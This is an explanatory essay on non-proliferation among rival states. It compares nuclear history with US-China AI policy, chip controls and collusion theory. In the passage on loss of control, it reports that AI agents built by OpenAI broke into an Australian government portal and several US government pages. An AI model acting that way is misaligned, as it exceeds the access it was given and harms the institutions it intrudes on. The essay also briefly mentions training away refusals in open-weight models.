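# Why a State That Wants the Lead in AI May Want Others Barred from It: Non-Proliferation among Adversaries

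## What does it mean for adversaries to want non-proliferation?

Non-proliferation is policy that aims to stop more actors from acquiring a capability that some already have. The term is mainly used for nuclear weapons, where since the 1960s it has covered a treaty, inspections and many export rules. Officials and researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because the most capable AI models can help with cyberattacks and perhaps with biological weapons. The governments that most want non-proliferation usually have the capability themselves, and some of them are each other's adversaries. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union promoted the nuclear treaty together while each kept thousands of warheads for use against the other.

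A state may race a rival to build a technology while asking that rival to help contain it, because it considers the technology too dangerous to spread. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, held both of these apparently contradictory positions in remarks to CNBC in May 2026. David Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI, while the two governments were preparing a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead.

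Most of the contradiction goes away once one asks whom the state wants to bar.

### Three aims under one name

In a technology race, the leader is the state ahead and the laggard is the state behind. A third party is any other actor, whether a state or a non-state group such as a criminal gang. In AI, the United States claims to be the leader and treats China as the laggard.

A leading state may want to keep a capability from its main rival. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 with export controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, said in April 2024 that they restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Nobody expects the rival to consent to such a policy.

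The leading state may also want to keep the capability from third parties, which makes its rival a possible partner. If both states have the capability, or soon will, either could sell it, leak it or give it to an ally, so neither can keep it from third parties without the other's help. Political scientists call this kind of cooperation between rival powers collusion, though the term doesn't imply anything illegal.

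The most demanding aim is to keep the capability from everyone, including oneself. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, recounts that under the plan nations would have surrendered the technology to an international body with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Washington currently rejects any such arrangement for AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders in November that his government opposes "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his administration's word for AI).

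These aims can succeed or fail separately. Suppose China built a model equal to the best American one, and both governments then kept such models from everybody else. The United States would have failed to hold back its rival but succeeded in preventing the spread of such models to third parties.

People confuse these aims partly because one measure can serve two of them. In mid-November 2026 BIS issued a rule on advanced chips in foreign data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists China among the restricted countries, along with Iran, North Korea, Cuba and others. The rule is familiar non-proliferation when applied to North Korea, but when applied to China it mainly protects a lead. The two aims were easier to separate in the nuclear case. When the treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had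 had the bomb for nearly twenty years, and nobody in Washington could still hope to keep it from Moscow. In AI the United States wants to stay ahead of China and also wants China's help in preventing proliferation.

### Arms control, disarmament, denial and trade protection

In arms control, rivals agree to limit their own weapons or how they use them. The standard examples are two accords from 1972, which Cameron (2020) describes in *What History Can Teach*. One froze American and Soviet missile launchers at rough parity, and the other banned nationwide missile defences. Neither restricted a third party. The understanding reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is also a loose kind of arms control, since it concerns how the United States and China use AI and does not bar anyone from having it.

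Some agreements serve as both arms control and non-proliferation. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This restrained the superpowers, though they could still test underground, and made it far harder for non-nuclear states that signed to develop a first bomb. Cameron, like many historians, classes the test ban, the non-proliferation treaty and the 1972 accords all as arms control. The distinction is still useful because arms control places the burden on states that have the weapons, while non-proliferation places most of it on those that do not.

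Disarmament goes further than arms control because it requires states to give up weapons they already hold, and eventually all of them. A freeze at parity does not count as disarmament because states keep the weapons they have.

Denial, one of several methods of non-proliferation, means stopping another actor from getting a capability by withholding inputs, knowledge or access, with or without an agreement. Another method is to offer protection with an implied threat to withdraw it. West Germany stayed non-nuclear in part because the United States committed to keeping a sizeable force there, and Bonn knew that building a bomb would jeopardize that commitment. A state that cares little about proliferation in general may also use denial simply to make its rival fall behind.

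Ordinary trade protection shields domestic producers from foreign competition, whereas denying technology to foreign buyers normally reduces those producers' sales. BIS (2026), announcing the November rule, said it was committed to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes", so the policy is to sell to most of the world and withhold from a few. The two aims can still overlap. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, an account of controls from December 2024 by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the government wanted both to delay China's advanced AI and to impair the development of its own chip industry. BIS justified both on national security grounds, but a weaker Chinese chip industry is also a weaker competitor for American firms. One sign of the motive is whether the government accepts lost business. A government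 that cared only about the revenue of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, would let the company sell China its best product. Bessent told CNBC in November that the H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get under licence.

### The nuclear bargain

Most of this thinking draws on the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the superpowers and other states negotiated in the 1960s and which took effect in 1970. The treaty separates nuclear-weapon states from non-nuclear-weapon states by a cutoff date. Article IX, in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that test: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A state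 that built a bomb later can join only by giving it up and becoming a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The treaty does not ban them from helping one another make weapons. The remaining parties promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. They also accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the fissile material in their peaceful nuclear activities, a duty the treaty does not place on the five. All parties agree to deny fissile material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states except under safeguards.

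In exchange, the states without the bomb got three promises. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V offers them, at low cost, the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use for excavation. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament.

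Cameron draws on two scholars who think the treaty's bargain was looser than commonly believed. Matthew Harries points out that Article VI obliges states to pursue disarmament measures but not to conclude any. Dane Swango found only a weak link between joining the treaty and receiving civil nuclear help. Parties could keep working with states outside the treaty, and the United States was wary of cutting off important holdouts such as Brazil.

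Any party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so each of the five can veto changes to its own privileges. The treaty's original term was twenty-five years, but in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, including its division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

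### What there is to withhold in AI

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses. An inspector can tell a power reactor from a warhead, but the same AI model often has both uses. In the spring of 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, exposed serious security flaws in software. Banks hurried to repair their systems, and Lawder reported that officials worried criminals or terrorists would use the same ability to disrupt the financial system.

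A state that wants to keep others from obtaining a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) must guard four things.

Chips are the advanced processors that train and run the models. Several of the researchers in Hatz's review compare them to fissile material because they are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. The comparison is imperfect because chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and because people can use them without owning them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it. The November rule extends American controls to such rentals above a threshold that TechCrunch estimates is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote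 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it and needs only enough chips to run it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the file once it is published. Sastry and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, see no direct nuclear parallel to such a release and note that it could undermine hardware-based controls.

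Developers that keep a model's weights to themselves sell access to it, so customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Access is the easiest of the four to withdraw, because the developer can turn a customer away, block some kinds of request or close an account. But a customer can still train a second model on the first one's answers to reproduce its abilities, a technique called distillation.

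Know-how is the knowledge of how to train a frontier model, and much of it is in the heads of a few thousand engineers. The philosopher Toby Ord, another of Hatz's co-authors, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme. He concluded that even with security as good as the Manhattan Project's, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

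Which of these a state should guard depends on whom it wants to bar. Chip controls can slow a rival government that needs tens of thousands of processors to train its own models, but they do little to stop a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a few.

Barring third parties from AI reduces some dangers more than others. Washington and Beijing both worry about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and AI agents that act without supervision, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Barring third parties reduces the first two risks because fewer people would have AI they could use for a cyberattack or a pathogen. It does less against loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and may not be able to stop. Veja reports that agents belonging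 to OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages. No restriction on China or on terrorists would have prevented this, because the systems were the leader's own. Having fewer developers would reduce the chances of such an accident, but the remedy has to include limits on the leader.

### Rational is not the same as fair

In the study of strategy, a policy is rational if it serves the state's own aims, even if those aims are bad or the policy is unfair to others. This definition treats a state as having one set of aims, which is a simplification. For example, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its November rule, and WilmerHale took this as evidence of a split inside the government over whether to issue it.

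States that support non-proliferation for selfish reasons can still benefit others. According to *Durable institution under fire*, an article on the NPT's prospects, the superpowers backed the treaty to maintain their military advantages, keep influence over allies and stay out of nuclear wars among weaker states. But a country without the bomb also gains if its neighbours cannot get one. Harries argues that a decisive number of non-nuclear states valued this mutual security more than holding out for disarmament.

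Many governments benefited from the treaty but resented its terms, and some refused to endorse them. When the UN General Assembly voted on it in 1968, four states voted against and twenty-one abstained, including India, Brazil and France, according to the roll-call printed by the IAEA. Governments have complained ever since about an exclusive club of five. China's president, Xi Jinping, made a related complaint about AI in July 2026, when he warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices". The warning serves China's interests, since China is the main target of American chip controls and is promoting open-source AI to developing countries. But self-interest does not make the warning wrong, just as it did not make the superpowers wrong about the danger of more nuclear states.

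## What does a leading state lose when a dangerous capability spreads?

Even a state that nobody could invade loses leverage over a weaker country that gets nuclear weapons. The United States can send aircraft carriers and ground troops to most regions of the world, an ability that strategists call power projection. Other governments take its demands more seriously because they know it could attack. But if it attacked a government with nuclear weapons, it could lose an army, an overseas base or a city, and few disputes with a small country are worth that risk. Nuclear weapons are equalising weapons, meaning that they narrow the gap between weak and strong states.

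### The freedom to use force

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, proposed that how much a state is harmed when another country gets nuclear weapons depends on whether it can project military power over that country. A state that can do so loses the option of using force there, and its threats carry less weight. It may also face crises that the new nuclear state starts because it feels safe from attack. Kroenig complained that scholars had overlooked these differences between states and argued only over whether the spread of nuclear weapons was good or bad for the world as a whole.

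A state that could never have attacked the newcomer loses much less. It may even benefit, because the new bomb constrains stronger states more than weak ones. Kroenig's theory therefore predicts that many governments will be indifferent to a bomb in a distant region, and that some will help build it. France assisted Israel's nuclear programme from 1959 to 1965, after the Suez crisis of 1956 had shown how far France's ability to project force had declined. China helped Pakistan, whose bomb would be a counterweight to India.

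A simpler explanation is that states oppose bombs for their enemies and tolerate them for their friends. In *Force or Friendship?*, Kroenig tested both explanations against the policies of the great powers between 1945 and 2000. He found some support for both, but significantly more for power projection. Both predict that the United States would oppose a bomb for a hostile state within its reach, such as Iran, so friendly states are the better test. Britain is a mixed case. Right after the Second World War, the United States moved to cut off the nuclear cooperation it had promised to Britain, its partner in the Manhattan Project (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, *The End of Inhibition*, 2023). That fits Kroenig's theory, but the United States resumed the cooperation in 1958, which seems to fit the friendship explanation better.

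North Korea is the clearest recent example of lost freedom of action. Anderson and colleagues think its high-yield weapons and its missiles that can reach the United States have made American military operations in the region riskier. American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, when Iran had no bomb, but no president has attacked North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006. The comparison is imperfect, because North Korea could shell Seoul long before it had a bomb. Lesser weapons can deter too. In January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq. The attack left 110 of them with traumatic brain injuries, and President Trump decided against a military response.

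Anderson and colleagues add another reason why the strongest states care most about non-proliferation. They argue that it is a public good, which benefits countries whether or not they contribute to it, and that the most powerful state's interests are closest to those of the system as a whole. Both this account and Kroenig's explain why smaller states leave most of the work to Washington, but the public-good account implies that those states want the effort to succeed, while Kroenig's implies that some of them would be pleased to see it fail.

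Kroenig's theory also implies that a state's attitude toward nuclear proliferation should change as its reach grows. Anderson and colleagues cite an index of the resources needed for conventional war, in which China's share of world power rose from 11 percent in 1989 to 23 percent in 2016. If Kroenig is right, China now has more to lose from new nuclear states than when it helped Pakistan.

### Allies with bombs of their own

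A leading state also has reasons to deny the bomb to its friends. An ally that relies on American protection has to listen to American advice, and it needs that protection less once it can deter an attack by itself. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues that the United States has tried to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies alike. These strategies of inhibition, as he calls them, range from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action. In his view, they serve to protect the United States from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom of action, and any benefit to the rest of the world is a welcome by-product.

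The United States protected Britain, and may have lost some influence over it when Britain got the bomb. Mark Bell, one of Anderson's co-authors, argued in an earlier article that the bomb let Britain act more independently of the United States in the 1950s. The historian Hal Brands reviewed that article in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews on non-proliferation. Brands accepted that the British wanted independence, but noted that Bell had no evidence that the bomb changed British policy in the cases Bell studied.

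An ally's nuclear weapons could also draw the leading state into a war. The United States had promised to defend West Germany, and Dean Rusk, President Kennedy's secretary of state, observed that Moscow might treat an independent West German nuclear force as a cause for war. Nuclear crises between smaller states would be a problem for the United States whether or not it intervened, as Cameron recounts. If it intervened against a Soviet ally, the fighting could grow into a war between the superpowers. If it stayed out, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency feared, it might end up renouncing its commitments all over the world.

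The United States went to great lengths to avoid these outcomes. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes how it risked a global war to defend West Berlin, which lay 100 miles inside enemy territory and had no geostrategic value. It also built far larger and more sophisticated nuclear forces than it needed to deter an attack on itself. Gavin thinks it did so largely to convince allies that they did not need their own bombs.

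Flexible response, the American strategy of the 1960s, called for more conventional troops in Europe so that NATO would not have to answer every attack with nuclear weapons. Yet Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who announced the strategy, was pressing for steep cuts in those troops. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, concludes that the strategy was as much about keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons as about deterring the Soviet Union.

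Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the Maddux and Macdonald collection, thinks Gavin makes American policy look too consistent. In the late 1950s the United States was sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies to strengthen them against the Soviet Union, and non-proliferation took priority only in the 1960s. Nuti attributes the change mainly to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made it too dangerous to leave allies with any control over American weapons. A leading state that values denial highly may still suspend it when it needs an ally badly enough. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explained that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

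### Neighbours that follow

When one country gets the bomb, its neighbours may want one for protection or prestige. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, how to respond. The committee feared that India and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) would follow China, and that Germany and other European countries would then do the same. In Cameron's account, the committee expected American influence to shrink in Asia and the Middle East and eventually in Europe.

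Until then, most American officials had regretted the spread of nuclear weapons but thought they could do little about it. According to Gavin, Rusk was among those who suggested acting first by giving the bomb to friendly countries such as India and Japan. The committee considered options ranging from forcing existing nuclear states to disarm to helping more countries arm. It recommended making non-proliferation a far higher priority, using every policy short of preventive action, and Johnson personally intervened to bring about the change.

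The fear of a chain reaction was partly justified. McNamara had estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany could build nuclear weapons in the near term: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Of these eight, China, India, South Africa and Israel eventually did. This record cannot show how strongly one country's bomb pushes its neighbours to build their own, because the United States was working to prevent that the whole time.

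When one state gains a dangerous capability, the leading state may have to make new commitments to stop that state's neighbours from seeking it too. North Korea's arsenal has led some South Koreans to call for a bomb of their own. In April 2023 the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear matters and to make its strategic forces more visible around the peninsula. In return, South Korea reaffirmed promises it had already made. Anderson and colleagues see this as the United States offering more to keep South Korea non-nuclear.

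### More places for something to go wrong

Each new arsenal adds storage sites, crews and convoys where an accident or theft could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that every nuclear state had a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident somewhere would be about 5 percent a year with five nuclear states and about 10 percent with ten. A new nuclear state's risk might be lower because it has few weapons, or higher because it has little experience with them.

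Even a rich alliance can struggle to keep control of its nuclear weapons. Nuti recounts that when the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American bases in Europe in 1960, it found that US control over the weapons shared with allies had become dangerously weak. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 was more alarming because it left nuclear weapons in four countries instead of one. The United States helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give theirs up. It also paid to secure nuclear materials across the former Soviet Union, with bipartisan support in Congress. Guarding a former enemy's stockpile made sense because stolen material could end up in a bomb used against the United States.

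### Attackers who are hard to deter

Theft is most frightening when the thief might be a terrorist group. Deterrence works by threatening to punish an attacker, so it requires knowing who attacked and being able to strike something they value. A small group may have no cities or army to lose, as a government does, and its members may be willing to die. A leading state that could live with one more nuclear-armed state might therefore still find a nuclear-armed terrorist group intolerable.

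AI could give non-state groups abilities that only states used to have. Kyle Chan calls this "malicious uplift" in *AI risks from non-state actors*, the lead essay in a 2026 collection by American and Chinese experts from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chan notes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform all but the best human programmers. A group could run many AI agents at once in a cyberattack, or get help with dispersing a pathogen, a step that would otherwise be a key bottleneck. Chan also worries that a group could disguise its attack as the work of another country and bring two governments close to war.

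Chan describes what could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. Similar warnings have proved exaggerated before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials treated a terrorist nuclear weapon as likely, a view Gavin calls alarmist at best. He allows that costly precautions may be why no nuclear attack has happened, though he suspects they were out of proportion to the threat.

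The absence of nuclear terrorism is only partly reassuring about AI, because a terrorist group cannot make fissile material and would have to get it from a state. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, attributes that absence to strict controls on materials, governments' duty to regulate firms and individuals, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He doubts this system can be applied to AI, which is cheap, commercial and already in many hands. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings adds that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make weapons programmes easier to monitor.

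Governments can also protect themselves without withholding AI. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, argues that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily. Fixing those problems reduces the danger no matter who has the models. Qi also warns that broad restrictions could hold back poorer countries.

Kroenig's argument about winners and losers applies poorly to non-state groups. China could see an advantage in a Pakistani bomb because it constrained India. But neither China nor most weak states would gain anything from a criminal gang that could shut down power grids anywhere. Their shared vulnerability to such groups is one reason rivals might cooperate.

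### Would more nuclear states be more careful?

Knopf (2002) observes in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that public discussion in most countries assumes the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz challenged this assumption in a 1981 essay subtitled *More May Be Better*. He reasoned that governments go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. A government that attacks a non-nuclear country can hope for a quick victory, and if it fails, it may lose only part of its army. If its target has nuclear weapons, the attacker could lose its cities, and even a small chance of that outweighs almost any gain from conquest.

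In Waltz's view, a few weapons are enough if some would survive a surprise attack and could be fired back. A state with this ability, which strategists call a second-strike capability, can worry less about its neighbours' armies and has less reason to attack them first. Waltz thought this would hold for almost any government, whatever its ideology, and he favoured a gradual spread of nuclear weapons over a rapid spread or none. He also thought American opposition would fail wherever a country felt insecure enough to want the bomb.

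The main evidence for Waltz's view is that the great powers have not fought one another since 1945, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. But Waltz also credited the peace to bipolarity, the division of power between two superpowers. Because bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to peace during the Cold War.

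Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent in this debate, objected that the military organisations that look after nuclear weapons do not behave like a single rational government. Officers who see war as inevitable may press for a preventive attack while the rival is still weak, especially where civilians have little control over the army. An organisation may also fail to protect its weapons from a first strike because protecting them would disrupt its routines. And it will have accidents, even if it tries hard to avoid them.

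Sagan found many of his examples in the United States, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear state would have. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots who thought war had begun ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before take-off.

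Waltz's supporters reply that the few attacks on nuclear facilities have not led to wider wars. They also argue that a small, badly protected arsenal still deters, because an attacker can seldom be sure of destroying every weapon. They see deterrence at work in the same short record where their critics see a good deal of luck. Gavin thinks nobody knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. The record also becomes less useful as the number of nuclear states grows. Narang and Sagan's more recent collection, *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, begins with deterrence among several nuclear powers at once, where a force built to deter one rival may alarm another.

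Bell distinguishes six ways a state may use its new nuclear weapons, including for aggression, greater independence from allies and compromise. His study of Britain offers some evidence that a leading state cannot assume a new nuclear state will be either cautious or reckless.

### The leader's loss if Waltz is right

If Waltz is right that the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely, the leader would have less to fear from its allies' quarrels and from crises between new nuclear states. But it would still lose much of its freedom to use force, because the caution that makes the world safer would restrain the leader too. Its allies would also need it less. Waltz even argued that nuclear weapons make alliances obsolete. If so, the United States would save the cost of protecting other countries but lose influence over them.

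The United States would get little in return. According to *Rethinking the Bomb*, it has faced almost no threat of conquest since its civil war ended in 1865, so it has less need than most states of the protection that Waltz describes. If it had wanted only to be safe from invasion, it could have kept a small arsenal and accepted that others would build theirs. Instead it sought nuclear superiority and worked to stop the spread. Gavin takes this as evidence that the theory behind Waltz's argument explains American policy poorly. This evidence does not prove Waltz wrong about what makes the world safer, since a leading state may prefer a more dangerous world in which it has more choices.

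Whether the leading state's own citizens should share that preference depends on how their state uses its freedom to act. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely out of fear of weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. An Iraqi bomb might have deterred the invasion and spared both countries a long war. But if Iraq had had a bomb when it seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States might not have dared to drive it out.

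## Why would two enemies work together to keep a capability from others?

A state that fears the spread of nuclear weapons still has to decide how much it will give up to stop it. A state that imposes sanctions loses some trade, and a threatened government may turn to that state's enemy for help. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), tries to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union accepted such losses and risks together while they were enemies. It uses a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how each side's best choice depends on what the others do. In its account, the superpowers could sustain coercion of a few states because most of the others stayed non-nuclear willingly.

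### The willing majority and the spoilers

Most states without nuclear weapons would prefer that few countries have them rather than many. In the model, these states abstain as long as they expect the others to abstain too. Sweden in the early 1960s was close to this type. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, recounts that its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb quickly and easily and had no desire to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one.

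A few governments, known as spoilers, want the bomb whatever everyone else does. A spoiler can do more damage than its own weapons would, because states willing to forgo the bomb were counting on its restraint. Hal Brands, reviewing the model in Maddux and Macdonald, stresses this point. A government is more likely to forgo the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its neighbours from getting one, because its restraint then won't leave it at a disadvantage.

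Kaplow (2014) proposes that governments form that expectation by looking at a treaty's track record. A member that has seen others keep their promises and violators punished has more reason to keep its own. Kaplow expects the record to matter most in agreements where a state gains little from its own restraint unless others also show restraint. Non-proliferation is such an agreement for a country like Sweden, though less so for a country with no rival in reach.

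### Who pays for the coercion

Only a very strong state can coerce a determined spoiler, and even a superpower may decide that it isn't worth the burden. Suppose, using invented numbers on a single scale, that a spoiler's success would do 10 units of harm to each superpower, through lost influence and added danger, and that coercing the spoiler would impose a burden of 14. Neither superpower will act alone, because the burden would exceed the harm it avoids. If they share the burden equally, each bears 7 to avoid a harm of 10, and both are better off.

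| What the superpowers do | Cost to the first | Cost to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 10 | 10 |
| The first acts alone | 14 | 0 |
| They share the cost | 7 | 7 |

Each superpower would most like the other to bear the whole 14. But the other would rather accept the loss of 10 than bear 14, so it will stop as soon as it notices that it is acting alone. A superpower that shirks saves 7 once. If cooperation then ends, it loses 10 instead of 7 each time another spoiler appears, and after three more spoilers it is worse off than if it had contributed. Enemies who distrust each other can keep a deal like this if each can see what the other is doing and both expect more spoilers.

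Cost-sharing is only part of the explanation. Coe and Vaynman also think each superpower wanted to avoid being exploited by the other, according to the reviews in Maddux and Macdonald. Suppose coercion cost 8, low enough for the United States to find it worthwhile to act alone. A country under American sanctions would look for another protector, and the Soviet Union could offer it arms, trade and diplomatic support. If losing that country to the Soviet side cost the United States another 4, the total would be 12, and the United States would do better to leave the country alone. If the Soviet Union promised not to court the country, the cost would fall back to 8.

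Much of the cooperation therefore consists of each side passing up an opportunity. The superpowers did not need a common fund, because each already had clients that relied on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, points out that each protected many non-nuclear states, which could do without the bomb if they were certain of that protection. Each superpower could press its own clients fairly easily, as long as the other did not offer them an alternative.

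Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because, as Elisabeth Roehrlich quotes them in her review, the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and left certain other states worse off. Secrecy was useful to both governments. The United States, for example, was asking West Germany to trust its protection while negotiating with the country West Germany most feared.

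### Both a bargain and a cartel

Before this model, scholars mostly explained the non-proliferation treaty in one of two ways. Some saw a grand bargain, in which states gave up the bomb in return for promises of nuclear assistance and disarmament. Others saw a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed a discriminatory arrangement on everyone else, as large firms might keep competitors out of a market.

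Coe and Vaynman consider each explanation incomplete. A bargain would not stop a government that wants the bomb more than anything the bargain offers, and once that government had the bomb, its neighbours would have less reason to abstain. A cartel could stop such a government, but it would not have the means to coerce everyone. Widespread non-proliferation requires the superpowers to coerce some states, which they have the means to do only if most states comply voluntarily.

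In the illustration, suppose many more countries become spoilers and the cost of coercing each one rises from 14 to 24. The cost could rise because countries under embargo can trade with one another, or because a superpower cannot credibly threaten twenty governments at once. Each superpower's share would then be 12, more than the 10 it would lose if the spoiler succeeded, so both would stop enforcing.

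The failure would then get worse even if governments' aims stayed the same. States that had abstained because others did would see the spoilers succeed, and some would start programmes, which would make coercion harder still. So the same countries could end up in a world with few nuclear states or one with many, depending on what they expected of one another at the start. In this model, a long period of success is reassuring because it keeps states' expectations of one another high, but a few visible failures could quickly undo it.

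The willing majority stays in the treaty mainly to get restraint from other states in return for its own. Peaceful nuclear assistance matters less, which fits Swango's finding that joining the treaty did little to help a country get it. Coe and Vaynman also report that their theory fits the data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

Historians have more doubts about Coe and Vaynman's account of how the collusion began. In that account, as the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald describe it, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but each held back because it saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. Both changed their minds after France became a difficult ally for Washington and China became one for Moscow. Nuti is unconvinced. He traces the American change to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United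 States, and he thinks Soviet leaders worried about Germany all along, much more than about China. In his view, non-proliferation was partly a product of a wider settlement between the superpowers.

If Nuti is right, the model could still correctly describe how the superpowers enforced the treaty. But it would be a poorer guide to when two enemies will start colluding, because trouble with newly armed allies might not be enough unless the two also had some reason to stabilise their own rivalry. Roehrlich raises a related problem. The superpowers helped set up the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1953 and 1957, so they had cooperated before the period when they change course in the model.

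### Rivals who compare themselves with each other

A common objection to any deal between enemies is that states may care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals. If a deal makes the United States richer by 5 and the Soviet Union richer by 8, the United States may refuse it because the Soviet Union could use the extra 3 against it. When two states care only about their lead over each other, no deal can satisfy both, since any improvement for one is a loss for the other.

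Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less with more than two competitors. When a few states dominate world politics, it may still influence which states cooperate with each other.

Suppose two rivals each have power of 100 and a third state has 20. A dangerous capability would raise the third state to 50. If the rivals keep the capability from it, they stay equal to each other, and each leads the third state by 80 instead of 50. Neither has to worry that the other gained more, because both gained the same amount. So two states that care only about their relative position can still agree to keep a capability from a third.

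The agreement becomes harder if one rival bears more of the burden. Suppose the first rival loses 5 points and the second loses 1, which leaves them at 95 and 99. The first now trails the second by 4 but leads the third state by 75, rather than by 50 without the agreement. It should accept unless a point lost to its main rival matters to it more than about six times as much as a point gained on the third state. During the Cold War the superpowers may well have cared that much more about each other, which is one reason the division of the burden could matter as much as its total size.

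Joseph Grieco thinks that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), he objected that the assumptions of Snidal's model let Snidal avoid the arguments he meant to answer. Snidal defended his central result.

The objection has some force in the nuclear case. The superpowers were so far ahead of everyone else that each compared itself mainly with the other, and even Snidal expects two such states to have trouble cooperating. The existence of a hundred weaker countries would not have changed that. Non-proliferation was easier to agree on than most deals because it could leave the balance between the superpowers unchanged. Missile cuts could not easily do this, since the two sides had different missiles and relied on them differently.

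### Small rewards, side deals and punishment

Verdier asked why the superpowers offered some countries a standard treaty, made separate deals with others and punished a few. He assumed that the nuclear powers act as one player and left out how they came to agree, which Coe and Vaynman explain.

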